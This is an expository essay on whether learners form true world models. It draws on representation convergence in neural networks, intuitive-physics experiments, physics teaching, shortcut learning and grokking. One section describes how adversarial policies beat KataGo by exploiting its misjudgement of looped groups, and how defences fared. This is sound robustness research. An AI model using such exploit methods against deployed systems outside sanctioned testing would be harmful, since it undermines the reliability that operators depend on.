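If varied demands push learners toward the truth, different learners should become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that this is happening to neural networks, including networks that learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photographs and written descriptions are like two sets of shadows of one world, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will converge on the same statistical model of that world. The hypothesis also predicts that larger networks and more varied data and tasks will speed up the convergence.

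One test of the hypothesis uses captioned photographs. For each photograph, researchers find the others that an image network represents most similarly. They then find the captions that a language network represents most similarly to the photograph's own caption, and count how many photograph-caption pairs appear in both lists. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is overwhelming evidence that networks are converging but no consensus on what they are converging to.

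Researchers also disagree about how much networks have come to share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defends a weaker, "Aristotelian" view that networks converge only on which items are close neighbours. After a correction for chance agreement, larger networks still shared more neighbours, but most of the increase with size disappeared on a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction itself can remove this increase, because it is applied to a score that takes the best match among two networks' many layers. They conclude that whether networks converge on the whole pattern is still an open question.

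*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that representations in larger networks match more closely, in large-scale relations as well as close neighbours, but that this trend weakens when the test requires distances to match more exactly. Two networks might both represent a dog as more like a wolf than like a car, but differ in how much more. The evidence so far is therefore stronger for a shared order of similarities than for shared distances. In the frog simulations, "veridical" likewise means roughly that order is preserved.

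Even close agreement wouldn't show that the networks are right. The four types of image network that Shah and colleagues tested all used the same shortcut. Agreement is good evidence of truth when learners would make different mistakes if they were wrong, but networks often learn from similar data and share many inductive biases. Nayebi proves that two agents must divide up their experience in the same way if both do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember nothing that the tests don't require. The agents then share only what the tests require, which may leave out much of the world.

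*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that networks can converge on a representation that matches reality if their tasks together cover all the ways in which the underlying data vary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* had suggested that specialised networks with limited energy might diverge. On the multi-task account, limited energy could help networks converge by removing activity that none of the tasks needs.

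### One demand, however strong

Stronger selection for a single task does not have the same effect as more tasks. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that a perfect policy for one goal contains *n* log *m* bits of information about its environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* is the number of actions available in each. This holds for any goal, provided that some outcomes are better than others. For 20 states and five actions, the policy contains about 46 bits, just enough to specify one action for each state. A complete model of such an environment can need 1,900 separate probabilities. Stricter selection for the one goal can bring an agent closer to the perfect policy, but once the agent reaches it, it learns nothing more from further selection.

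*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) makes a similar point about single decisions. An agent calculates its predictions from information it already has, so predicting how the world will respond can't lead to a better decision than that information allows. In principle, an agent could do just as well by predicting only the reward. The proof compares agents with the same information, not networks of the same size, so a world model might still make good decisions easier to learn. But even complete success at one task is weak evidence that an agent has a world model. Superhuman Go programs, for example, can still misjudge rare positions.

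People deal with moving objects in varied tasks, such as catching balls, pouring drinks, crossing roads and carrying trays. But hardly any of these tasks depends on what a ball does after it leaves a curved tube, so on this view a false belief about tubes could survive alongside accurate expectations about most other things.

Variety also helps only if the same model has to serve the different tasks. Berke and colleagues had to assume that perception uses one model in this way, because an animal with a separate interface for each goal could be wrong in a different way for each one. The agent theorems don't need this assumption, since they concern everything an agent's choices reveal, but they apply only to agents that do well on a very demanding set of goals. If people catch a ball with one system and answer questions about it with another, years of catching may do nothing to correct their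 answers.

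## Do the errors belong to the person or to the task?

Suppose the same person draws the path of a ball, tries to catch it, and then explains how it moved. If that person holds an impetus theory, they should make the same mistake all three times, because they use the theory in every task. If people have only p-prims, a new task can bring different ones to mind, so someone's drawing may not predict where they will hold out their hands. On the noisy Newton view, errors can also differ between tasks, because judging where a ball will land and judging when to let go of it involve different uncertainties. But the physical laws stay the same, so one model should predict the errors in every task once it includes the uncertainties specific to each.

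Earlier experiments could seldom test this, because they changed the problem and the format together. Researchers who found large errors had usually asked for drawings or explanations of tubes and pendulums, while those who found good performance had usually asked for a single judgement about a tower or a collision. Smith and colleagues therefore gave the same people one problem, a ball cut loose from a pendulum, in three formats.

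### Catching, releasing and drawing

In the catching task, a ball swung from a cord on a computer screen, and a picture of a knife marked where it would come loose. The person slid a bucket sideways to where they expected the ball to land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and the person chose when to cut the cord. The screen hid the falling ball, and people learned only whether it had landed in the bucket. After 480 trials, each person drew the ball's path on four paper diagrams, which showed the pendulum at different points in its swing. Three of the 35 students seemed to be answering at random, which left 32.

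The buckets were at three different heights, which helps to reveal what path a person expects. Call the length of the cord *L*. The ball swung 35 degrees to each side, so if the cord breaks at the lowest point, the ball sets off horizontally at a speed of √(2*gL*(1 − cos 35°)), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It takes a time of √(2*h*/*g*) to fall a height *h*. Multiplying the speed by the time gives the sideways distance:

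distance = 2 · √(*L* · *h* · (1 − cos 35°))

The lowest bucket was one cord length below the bottom of the swing, where the ball would be 0.85 cord lengths to the side. The highest was 0.4 cord lengths below, where the ball would be 0.54 cord lengths to the side. Someone who expected a straight, slanting path could place the lowest bucket correctly but would place the highest only 0.34 cord lengths to the side. Someone who expected the ball to drop straight down would place both buckets directly below the point where the cord was cut.

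Smith and colleagues compared five models of people's expectations. One used Newton's laws, with uncertainty about how far away the pendulum was and prediction errors that grew as the ball fell. In three others, the ball travelled in a straight line directly down, outward along the line of the cord, or at some other angle. In the fifth, the impetus model, the ball kept going along its arc for a fixed distance and then dropped.

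The Newtonian model described the catches and releases much better than any of the others. It also predicted people's mistakes. They tended to put the bucket too near the middle of the screen when catching, and they often overshot it when releasing. The model produced both patterns from the same laws with different uncertainties. To compare the drawings with the other tasks, the researchers extended each drawn path to find where it would cross the height of each bucket.

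| | Catching | Releasing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of people's average errors with the Newtonian model's errors | 0.92 | 0.93 | −0.41 |
| Average correlation of one person's errors with everyone else's | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

People made much the same mistakes as one another with the buckets, but their mistakes on paper varied from person to person. The Newtonian model best described 24 of the 32 students in the bucket tasks, but only seven drew paths that roughly fitted it. A person's drawings also hardly predicted their catches. The correlation between the two averaged 0.17, compared with 0.52 between one catch and the same person's other catches in the same situation.

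A false model best fitted the catches and releases of eight students, and for five of them it was the impetus model. If these students had a false theory, it should also have shaped their drawings, but none of the eight drew the kind of path their model implied.

This is a serious problem for the view that people carry one theory from task to task, but the pendulum is not that view's strongest case. Only 11 per cent of people drew impetus paths for the pendulum in an older study of the same diagrams, and nobody did in this one. For the tube, a third to a half of people draw curves. Someone could have a stable false belief about tubes that they never think of when they see a pendulum. Each student also made only four drawings, so the low correlations for drawing are uncertain.

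As with the collisions, the Newtonian model's good fit doesn't show that people reason with Newton's laws. The researchers gave three of the false models straight paths because a curved path could have matched the Newtonian one. The students evidently expected the ball to follow roughly the right curve, which they could have learned from watching things fall.

A second experiment tested whether people drew badly because the still paper diagrams gave them too little information. This time, 67 students used a mouse to draw the ball's path on a pendulum shown on a screen. About half watched it swing first, and the rest saw only the final position. When the cord broke at the lowest point, students who had watched the swing were less likely to draw the ball dropping straight down, apparently because they had noticed its sideways speed. At the top of the swing, where the ball is still for an instant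 and does drop straight down, only 6 per cent of those who had watched were right, compared with 24 per cent of the others. At the remaining points, watching made no detectable difference to how many people drew the correct curve. Watching therefore changed people's idea of the ball's speed, sometimes wrongly, but there was no sign that it led them to use better physics.

### A bad drawing of a good simulation

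A single system could also explain these results. People might use the same simulation to place the bucket and to draw the path, but draw the path badly. Placing a bucket requires only one point on the path, while drawing a line requires many, and someone who thinks a rough sketch is enough may draw a curve as a nearly straight line. In the first experiment, people often stopped their lines before the edge of the diagram, which suggests that they weren't trying to be exact.

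Smith and colleagues consider this possibility but think two systems more likely, mainly because people describe motion wrongly even when they haven't drawn anything. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), for example, found that people expect a thrown ball to keep speeding up long after it has left the hand. A noisy reading of a correct simulation is unlikely to produce that answer, since a ball thrown upward slows down from release until it reaches the top. Impetus theory doesn't predict it either, because a fading impetus should make the ball slow down. But this evidence is about descriptions, so it doesn't show whether the pendulum drawings came from a false rule or from careless copying.

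Smith and colleagues favor the explanation that people choose a system to suit the task. A bucket in slightly the wrong place misses the ball, so people have good reason to run a simulation. Nobody had told the students how their drawings would be marked, so "it will go down and to the right" may have seemed good enough.

### Experts whose memories disagreed with them

An earlier study, *Impetus Beliefs as Default Heuristics* (2001), suggests the opposite. The psychologists Maria Kozhevnikov and Mary Hegarty found that physics experts answered explicit questions about motion correctly but remembered the positions of moving objects as if they believed in impetus. When a moving object vanishes, people tend to remember it as having gone slightly further than it did. For rising objects, this forward shift was larger when the object was small. Kozhevnikov and Hegarty took this to mean that people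 expect larger, heavier objects to use up their impetus sooner. Under Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, an object's weight doesn't affect how far it rises from a given starting speed.

They concluded that people default to impetus when they have to respond at once, and can correct it with explicit knowledge if they have time to reflect. In the pendulum study, the more considered answer was wrong. The students had as much time as they wanted to draw, but they drew badly even though they had just placed buckets well.

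Differences between the participants explain part of the conflict. Explicit knowledge of physics depends on schooling, so experts can state the right answer while many undergraduates draw the wrong one. The two studies still disagree about people's quick, unspoken expectations, which seemed to follow impetus physics in one and Newton's laws in the other. Smith and colleagues point out that the shifts in memory may come from biases in perception rather than expectations about physics. They add that their catching and releasing trials lasted a few seconds, which should have given explicit beliefs time to interfere, but there was no sign that they did.

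The shifts could also come from an expectation that heavier things get pulled down harder, rather than from impetus. That expectation would explain why, in other experiments, people remembered large *falling* objects as having gone further than small ones. It is false too, and it resembles the one that made people accept impossibly fast falls for wooden spheres. So Kozhevnikov and Hegarty's finding is good evidence that experts can keep a false expectation about weight, but weaker evidence that the expectation is impetus.

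Jennifer Freyd and Kristine Jones (1994) showed people objects leaving a spiral tube and found a larger forward shift when the object kept curving than when it went straight. The shift is usually larger when an object moves as people expect, so this result suggests that they expected the curve. The effect appeared even in people who knew the relevant physics.

### Recognising the right path

*Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985) tested whether the correct path looks odd to people, as it should if their quick expectations about tubes are wrong. People picked out the natural path of a ball leaving McCloskey's curved tube, either from moving displays or from still pictures. Adults chose the straight path more often when they saw it in motion. No man preferred an impetus path in the moving displays, though some did in the still pictures. Among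 women, a curve was the most popular choice in the still pictures, and some also chose it in the moving displays. Differences in physics teaching did not explain the gap between men and women.

Fifth-grade children chose much as the men did and showed no preference for impetus paths. This fits poorly with the idea that school-age children have built a false theory of what tubes do, because children of about that age are the ones who do worse than younger children when they have to draw the path.

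So a person can draw a curved path for a ball, then watch a ball follow such a path and think it looks wrong. It is unclear why drawing and watching give different results. Telling adults to imagine the event did not improve their choices from still pictures. Yet in other experiments, people judged a pendulum's motion more accurately after imagining it swing, and better predicted when water would pour from a tilted cup after imagining the tilting. Kaiser and her colleagues suggested that people have a perceptual sense of natural motion that they can't easily use for other judgements. Smith and colleagues doubt that there is such a special sense. To judge whether a moving ball looks natural, a person has to follow its position from moment to moment, and a mental simulation provides those positions.

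But moving displays don't always help. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues, in *Influence of Animation on Dynamic Judgments*, concluded that they bring out accurate intuitions only when the physics depends on a single dimension of information. Proffitt and Gilden (1989), in *Understanding natural dynamics*, argue that this is because people can use only one salient dimension when they judge such events. One dimension is enough for a ball leaving a tube, because only the position of its centre at each moment matters.

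A ring takes about 15 per cent longer to roll down a slope than a solid disc, whatever their weights, because more of its energy goes into spinning. An observer who follows only each wheel's centre has no reason to expect this difference. Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990), in *Understanding wheel dynamics*, found that students made large errors about wheels both when they solved problems and when they watched wheels move. Bicycle racers and high school physics teachers misunderstood wheels in similar ways.

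This limits what we can conclude from the pendulum. That study's title places the differences "between tasks, not domains", but people get wheels wrong in more than one format. The same may be true of thrown balls, since Hecht and Bertamini think the mistake about acceleration affects perception as well as belief. Smith and colleagues suggest that errors about wheels come from a simulation that simplifies the shapes of objects. If so, the mind is applying roughly correct laws to a false description of the wheel, much as it may leave the cannonball out of the scene with the falling sphere. A new format would then help only if it led people to represent the missing detail.

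### When simulation costs too much

Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum, in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, propose that when people have more than one way to answer, they choose by weighing accuracy against effort. In their account, the value of a strategy is the expected benefit of its answer minus the expected effort of using it.

Some invented figures show how the same person could use different physics for the same problem. Suppose a simulation is right 90 per cent of the time and takes 3 points of effort, while a simple rule is right 70 per cent of the time and takes 0.5. If a correct answer earns 10 points, the simulation nets 9 − 3 = 6 on average and the rule nets 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, so the rule is the better choice. If a correct answer earns 20 points, the simulation is better, netting 15 to the rule's 13.5. Someone with a better model available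 can therefore keep using a false rule as long as mistakes matter little.

They tested the idea on balance beams, where psychologists have long thought that people use rules. One such rule is that the side with more weight goes down. It fails if three equal blocks sit two notches to the left of the pivot and two more sit four notches to the right. The right side goes down, because the turning effect is 3 × 2 = 6 on the left and 2 × 4 = 8 on the right. Across five experiments, neither rules nor simulation alone could explain people's predictions, and individuals seemed to use both.

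A model with two strategies and a flexible way of choosing between them can fit many patterns of answers. A more impressive finding is that when the researchers changed which kinds of beam people saw, people changed their mixture of strategies and became more efficient as a result. People can only estimate which strategy is better, because they can't know exactly how much a simulation would help without running it. Smith and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience which strategies are worth using.

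In *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025), Li, Ma and colleagues tried to find when people stop simulating. They showed 43 students pictures of cups containing marbles and asked how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The 54 conditions varied the shape of the cup, the shape and size of the marbles, and how full the cup was. On average, people overestimated small angles by about 8 degrees and underestimated large ones by about 10, with the switch from overestimating to underestimating at roughly 65 degrees.

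Below that point, a noisy simulation matched people's answers well (correlation 0.89), but it could not produce the underestimates above it. For those larger angles, a formula that added up contributions from the four features did well (0.84), though Li and colleagues had fitted it to the true angles, not to people's answers. A model that switched from simulation to the formula at 68 degrees had a typical error of 10.0 degrees over all conditions, compared with 12.1 for the formula alone and 17.5 for simulation alone. Li and colleagues propose that people turn an imagined cup at a steady speed, so large angles take longer to simulate, and that beyond a certain time people fall back on a rule.

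The evidence for a switch is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the switching point to fit the same answers they then used to judge the model. The models they compared also left out another explanation. Someone who is unsure of the angle, and who expects most cups to pour at around 65 degrees, should move every estimate toward 65. That would produce overestimates below 65 degrees and underestimates above it, with no change of strategy. The same kind of correction makes the moving block seem heavier in the noisy Newton model of collisions.

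Response times could distinguish the two explanations. If people simulate up to a limit and then switch, they should take longer as the angle grows, then speed up past the limit. If they only correct an uncertain simulation, they should keep taking longer as the angle grows. Li and colleagues had no measure of how long people spent simulating, so they inferred it from the angle.

These proposals also differ on which system is quick and which takes effort. In the marble study, simulation is slow and effortful, and the rule is quick. In the pendulum study, simulation is probably automatic, and putting an answer into words takes deliberate thought. For Kozhevnikov and Hegarty, the quick answer is the impetus rule. Researchers agree that people have more than one way to reason about motion, but they don't yet share a theory of two systems.

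### What would decide it

A 2025 review by Joshua Hartshorne and Mengguo Jing brings together research from education, developmental psychology and cognitive science, which have reached different conclusions about how well people understand physics. We should expect some of this disagreement if people's answers depend on how they are tested. Education researchers mostly ask students to explain or draw, and find misconceptions. Developmental psychologists often measure how long infants look at possible and impossible events, and find early competence. Cognitive scientists often ask for one judgement about objects on a screen, and find judgements close to Newtonian physics. Even within Kim and Spelke's project, watching and prediction tasks gave opposite results on whether children grasp gravity or inertia first.

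The evidence counts most against the view that each person has a single theory of motion and applies it everywhere. Noisy Newton still accounts for catching, releasing and many judgements about moving objects, but it doesn't account for people's drawings and explanations, and it accounts less well for the results with wheels. Knowledge in pieces fits the drawings well, since they varied from person to person and had little to do with the same people's catches. It doesn't by itself explain why nearly everyone made the same small mistakes with the buckets. A narrower version of the impetus view is still possible, in which people have a false belief about tubes and strings that they use mainly when they have to draw or explain.

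Repeating the pendulum experiment with the curved tube, where mistakes are common, would help to choose among the remaining explanations. The same people could place a cup to catch the ball, mark with a single dot on a diagram where it will cross a line, and draw its whole path. If the tube's curve has a radius of 50 centimetres, a ball that kept curving the same way for 30 centimetres after leaving the tube would end up almost 9 centimetres to the side of the straight path, so even a fairly wide cup would show which path a person expected.

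If one false belief guides every response, the cup, the dot and the line should all be off to the same side. If people have one good simulation but draw it badly, the dot should be about as accurate as the cup, because marking a dot requires only one point. If diagrams lead people to use a false rule, the dot should be as wrong as the line. Smith and colleagues suggest varying how much precision a drawing seems to require, which experimenters could do by paying people for accuracy. If people had been saving effort, some who drew curves should then draw straight lines, without being taught any physics.

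## Does more teaching, training or competition remove a false model?

Physics courses, more training data and strong opponents all remove some errors, but the false model often survives or comes back in a slightly different form. Paying people for accuracy could change their drawings of the tube only if they already had a better model and weren't using it. A physics course, by contrast, should give students a true model of motion and get rid of the false one. More data might do the same for a neural network, and strong opponents might do it for a game-playing program by beating it when it makes mistakes.

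### What a physics course changes

Ordinary exam problems are a poor test of whether students still believe in impetus, because students can often solve them by putting numbers into a formula. The Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test from 1992, has questions about motion that someone who has never studied physics can understand. One of them is a version of the curved-tube problem. Each question has five possible answers, and the wrong ones come from interviews with students, so people who hold common false beliefs tend to choose them. Guessing gives an average score of 20 per cent, and someone who reasons consistently from false beliefs may score lower.

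Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who took the inventory or an older test like it before and after the course. The classes started at very different levels, so Hake compared them by how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

gain = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before)

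The gain averaged 0.23 in 14 traditional courses, which relied on lectures, step-by-step lab exercises and exams with standard problems. It averaged 0.48 in 48 interactive courses, where students worked on problems and got immediate feedback, usually by discussing them with one another or the teacher. A class that began at 40 per cent would typically reach 54 per cent in a traditional course and 69 per cent in an interactive one. All the traditional courses had gains below 0.3, and no course of either kind reached 0.7.

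The figure for interactive courses is probably too high. Hake asked teachers to send in their results, and acknowledged that teachers with poor results seldom send them. The teachers also chose their own methods, so the better teachers may have chosen the interactive ones. One college teacher, Paul D'Alessandris, reported gains of 0.34, 0.47 and 0.63 in successive daytime classes as he revised the course materials, which suggests that the teaching itself matters. But in one term, with the same materials, the gain was 0.47 in a daytime class and 0.64 in an evening class, whose students were older and more dedicated.

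Better teaching may also be why Robertson's group found fewer impetus-like answers in 2022 than the original studies had.

Lectures may change so little because students in a traditional course seldom lose marks for a false belief about motion. On an exam question about how far a ball travels in three seconds, a student who believes in impetus can use the right formula and get the right answer. In an interactive course, the same student has to predict what will happen, and soon finds out the prediction was wrong.

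### Right answers that come late

Even a student who now answers correctly may still have the old belief. In 2012 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested this by giving 150 college students 200 scientific statements and recording the speed and accuracy of their answers, according to Scientific American. Students were slower and less accurate on statements that contradicted untaught intuition, such as "the earth orbits the sun", than on statements that agreed with it, such as "the moon orbits the earth". Shtulman concluded that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" earlier intuitions, as quoted from the paper in Occidental College's *Science fact or fiction*.

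A follow-up by Shtulman and a colleague, with 104 younger and 48 older adults, found signs of the old intuitions more than four decades after people had learned the science. This suggests that the old beliefs don't fade with time, because if they did, older people should show less of a delay.

In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2023) tried to remove the conflict by teaching. They asked 138 students to judge statements about life and matter, such as "bacteria need nutrients" and "air has weight". Halfway through, each student had a seven-minute lesson on one of the two topics, which also explained why common misconceptions about it were wrong. On the topic they had studied, the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. The delay on counterintuitive statements also shrank, from 138 to 101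 milliseconds, but it shrank about as much on the topic they had not studied. The lesson therefore seems to have improved students' accuracy without itself shortening the delay.

This fits the idea that the student first thinks of the old answer and then has to suppress it. But the delay has other possible explanations. In everyday use, "weight" means roughly how heavy something feels, and in that sense a cloud has none. Someone who hesitates over "clouds have weight" may be working out which sense the experimenters mean, and the everyday sense is not a false belief. People have also had more practice thinking about the weight of bricks than of bubbles. The experimenters matched the wording of the statements, but that does not make the facts equally familiar. Practice evidently matters, since it reduced the delay on both topics.

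Professional scientists are also slower on counterintuitive statements, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Shtulman and Young point out, a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may rarely think about whether plants are alive.

People with Alzheimer's disease provide better evidence that early ideas survive, because they tend to fall back on intuitive explanations even when they have plenty of time to answer. The disease weakens the ability to suppress a response, so the old ideas may have been there all along. Or the patients may have lost the science they learned and worked out the same ideas again from how things look. For example, the sun appears to move by itself, so anyone could conclude that it is alive. If people can rebuild a false belief this easily, they might return to it even after teaching had erased it completely.

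### What a network learns but does not use

With a neural network, researchers can look for the better model directly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and in 95 per cent of the training pictures the background matches the bird. They scored each network on its worst group, the combination of bird and background it got wrong most often. They then tested each network again with the birds on a plain grey background.

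| Training pictures | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that had never seen a mismatched background scored below chance on its worst group, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as any of the other networks. It had learned what the birds look like, but its answer usually depended more on the background than on the bird.

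The 73.8 per cent is weaker evidence of a shortcut. A network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned the shortcut, yet it scored just 75.2 per cent when tested with the scenery restored. Scenery may therefore confuse a network that has not learned to ignore it, even if the network has never used it as a cue.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a whole picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background. In an invented example, a positive score means "water bird". A duck on land gets +2 for the bird and −3 for the background, which makes −1, so the network classifies it as a land bird. On a grey background, only the +2 remains, and the classification is correct. If the background counted for a tenth as much, the duck on land would score +1.7 and also be classified correctly.

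Last-layer retraining makes this kind of correction. The earlier layers of a network turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer, on a small set of pictures where the background did not predict the kind of bird. This matched or beat methods that require much more computation on standard tests.

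These bird networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have learned a good deal about birds beforehand. But Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of the training pictures, the researchers could read the harder feature from the network's internal activity with nearly the best possible accuracy. The method failed when the digit always matched the label and the harder image was a car or a truck. So a network can rely on a shortcut and still learn the core feature, but it may not learn that feature if the training data never require it.

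Retraining the last layer also leaves the shortcut feature inside the network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. Someone also has to know what the shortcut is before they can collect examples where it fails.

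### When the general rule becomes cheaper

Sometimes further training on the same data does replace a poor solution with a better one. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later, after its training error has almost vanished, it starts to get the new ones right. This is surprising because the network seems to have nothing left to learn from its training examples.

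Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this by the size of the network's weights. Researchers often train networks with weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights:

total loss = prediction error + (α/2) · (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a network could either memorise a set of sums or learn a general method for adding. Both would give the right answers on the training examples, but one may need smaller weights to give them with the same confidence. Gradient descent can then reduce the total loss by strengthening the part of the network that needs smaller weights and weakening the other.

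The general method needs smaller weights than memorising if there are enough examples. Each new example adds to what the network has to memorise, while the general method already covers it. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising takes 2 units of squared weight per example, and the general method takes 600 units however many examples there are. Memorising 100 examples then takes 200 units, less than the general method. The two are equal at 300 examples, and memorising 1,000 examples takes 2,000 units, more than three times as much as the general method.

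The network still memorises first because it learns the general solution more slowly. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues gave both solutions the same learning speed, and the delay disappeared. When they made the general solution less efficient than memorisation, it never replaced memorisation.

Their theory also predicted that a network that has learned the general method should go back to memorising if it continues training on a much smaller set of examples, because memorising then becomes more efficient again. Nobody had reported this effect before. When Varma and colleagues tested the prediction, the network's accuracy on new examples collapsed, which they call "ungrokking". Further training can therefore undo a correct model without any evidence against it, because too few examples remain to favour the general method over memorising.

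The same reasoning suggests when more training will remove a shortcut. If the shortcut works on every training example, more examples of the same kind add no exceptions to memorise, so there is no reason for it to disappear. If it fails on a fixed share of them, the exceptions accumulate as the data grow, and at some point the core rule should become simpler than the shortcut plus its exceptions. The networks that Marty and colleagues trained on coloured digits did switch from colour to shape as the number of examples increased.

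Longer training on the same examples helps only if the better rule needs smaller weights than the shortcut. In the task that Puli and colleagues studied, the shortcut needed smaller weights, so even very long training did not help.

Newer work on large models does not suggest that scale alone solves the problem. The large X-ray models that Cooke, Jung and colleagues tested in 2026 still seemed to use one disease as a cue for others. Adding hospitals to the training data breaks any link between a disease and one hospital's equipment, but not the link between two diseases that usually occur together everywhere.

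### The loops that Go programs misjudge

Competition might expose errors better than a fixed set of examples does, because opponents look for weaknesses. KataGo, a very strong program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network that judges positions with a search through possible continuations. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

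In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it won 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It gets KataGo to form a large loop of stones, then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture. Letting KataGo search ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, lowered the adversary's win rate only to 72 per cent.

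One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from records of these games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Several other strong Go programs also misjudge loops.

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network could count a group's liberties by having each stone add its own to a running total and pass it on. This works if the group forms a line or a branching tree. But in a loop with eight liberties, the total would reach eight after one circuit and, unless something marked where the count began, continue to sixteen. The network would then rate a loop in serious danger as safe.

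Wu thought this was more than 70 per cent likely to be roughly right. In many positions, changing just enough to break the loop removes the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues also found that breaking a loop by changing a single stone altered the activity of a few parts of the network, and that training on loops changed the same parts.

The proposed rule works well in ordinary Go. Wu estimated that large loops whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. According to a post in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, the group often survives even when the simple count is wrong.

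Self-play did not expose the error because both players had it. Suppose Black has a loop that White could capture. White's network also rates the loop as safe, so White plays elsewhere, the loop survives, and the result seems to confirm that it was safe. A program that plays only copies of itself gets little practice with mistakes that it can't already punish, even though an idealised form of self-play leads in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

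### What the defences achieved

After the discovery, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with loops, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. But when researchers trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it learned to win with new kinds of loops.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo and training the adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. The table shows how often a newly trained adversary won by attacking a loop. More search makes a program harder to beat, so percentages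 measured with different amounts of search are not comparable.

| Program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no training on loops | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. For example, one adversary trained against the nine-round version won 81 per cent of games when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. The new loops differed from the old ones mainly in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences slight and can defend against one kind about as easily as another. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of loops without learning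 to judge loops in general.

The transformer result shows that Wu's explanation can't depend entirely on information passing between neighbouring points. Wu's other argument, that loops were too rare for a network to learn a more complicated rule, could apply to any network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, though they have not ruled out that a much deeper transformer would do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs reduced the attack's average success from 70 to 24 per cent, but only against an existing adversary. The adversary that Wang's group had trained against KataGo won only 2.5 per cent of games against the vision transformer at 512 positions per move, but further training produced one that won 78 per cent even when the transformer searched far more positions.

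Go programs still struggle with circular groups, among other things, according to Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

### When a false model lasts

We can work out roughly when it pays to replace a false model. Suppose a learner will meet *N* cases, a share *p* of them expose the error, and each of these costs the learner *c* on average. If the better model costs an extra *K* to learn and use, replacing the false one is worthwhile when

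*N* · *p* · *c* > *K*

So a false model can last because the situations that expose it are rare, because its errors do little harm, or because the better model takes a lot of effort or computation. It can also last after the learner has learned the better model, if nothing makes the learner give up the old one.

Rarity helps explain why KataGo originally misjudged loops and why people can go through life with a false belief about curved tubes, but it can't explain everything. In each of the nine rounds of training, 18 per cent of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary, and it still lost to new kinds of loops. Mismatched backgrounds are not rare in Waterbirds either, since they make up 5 per cent of the training pictures.

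The consequences of an error depend on whether an opponent or a course penalizes it. A misjudged loop can lose a whole game, but in self-play it usually went unpunished because the opponent misjudged the loop too. A student who believes in impetus may likewise lose few marks in a traditional course. Interactive courses make a wrong prediction matter at once, which would explain why they have larger gains even when they cover the same physics.

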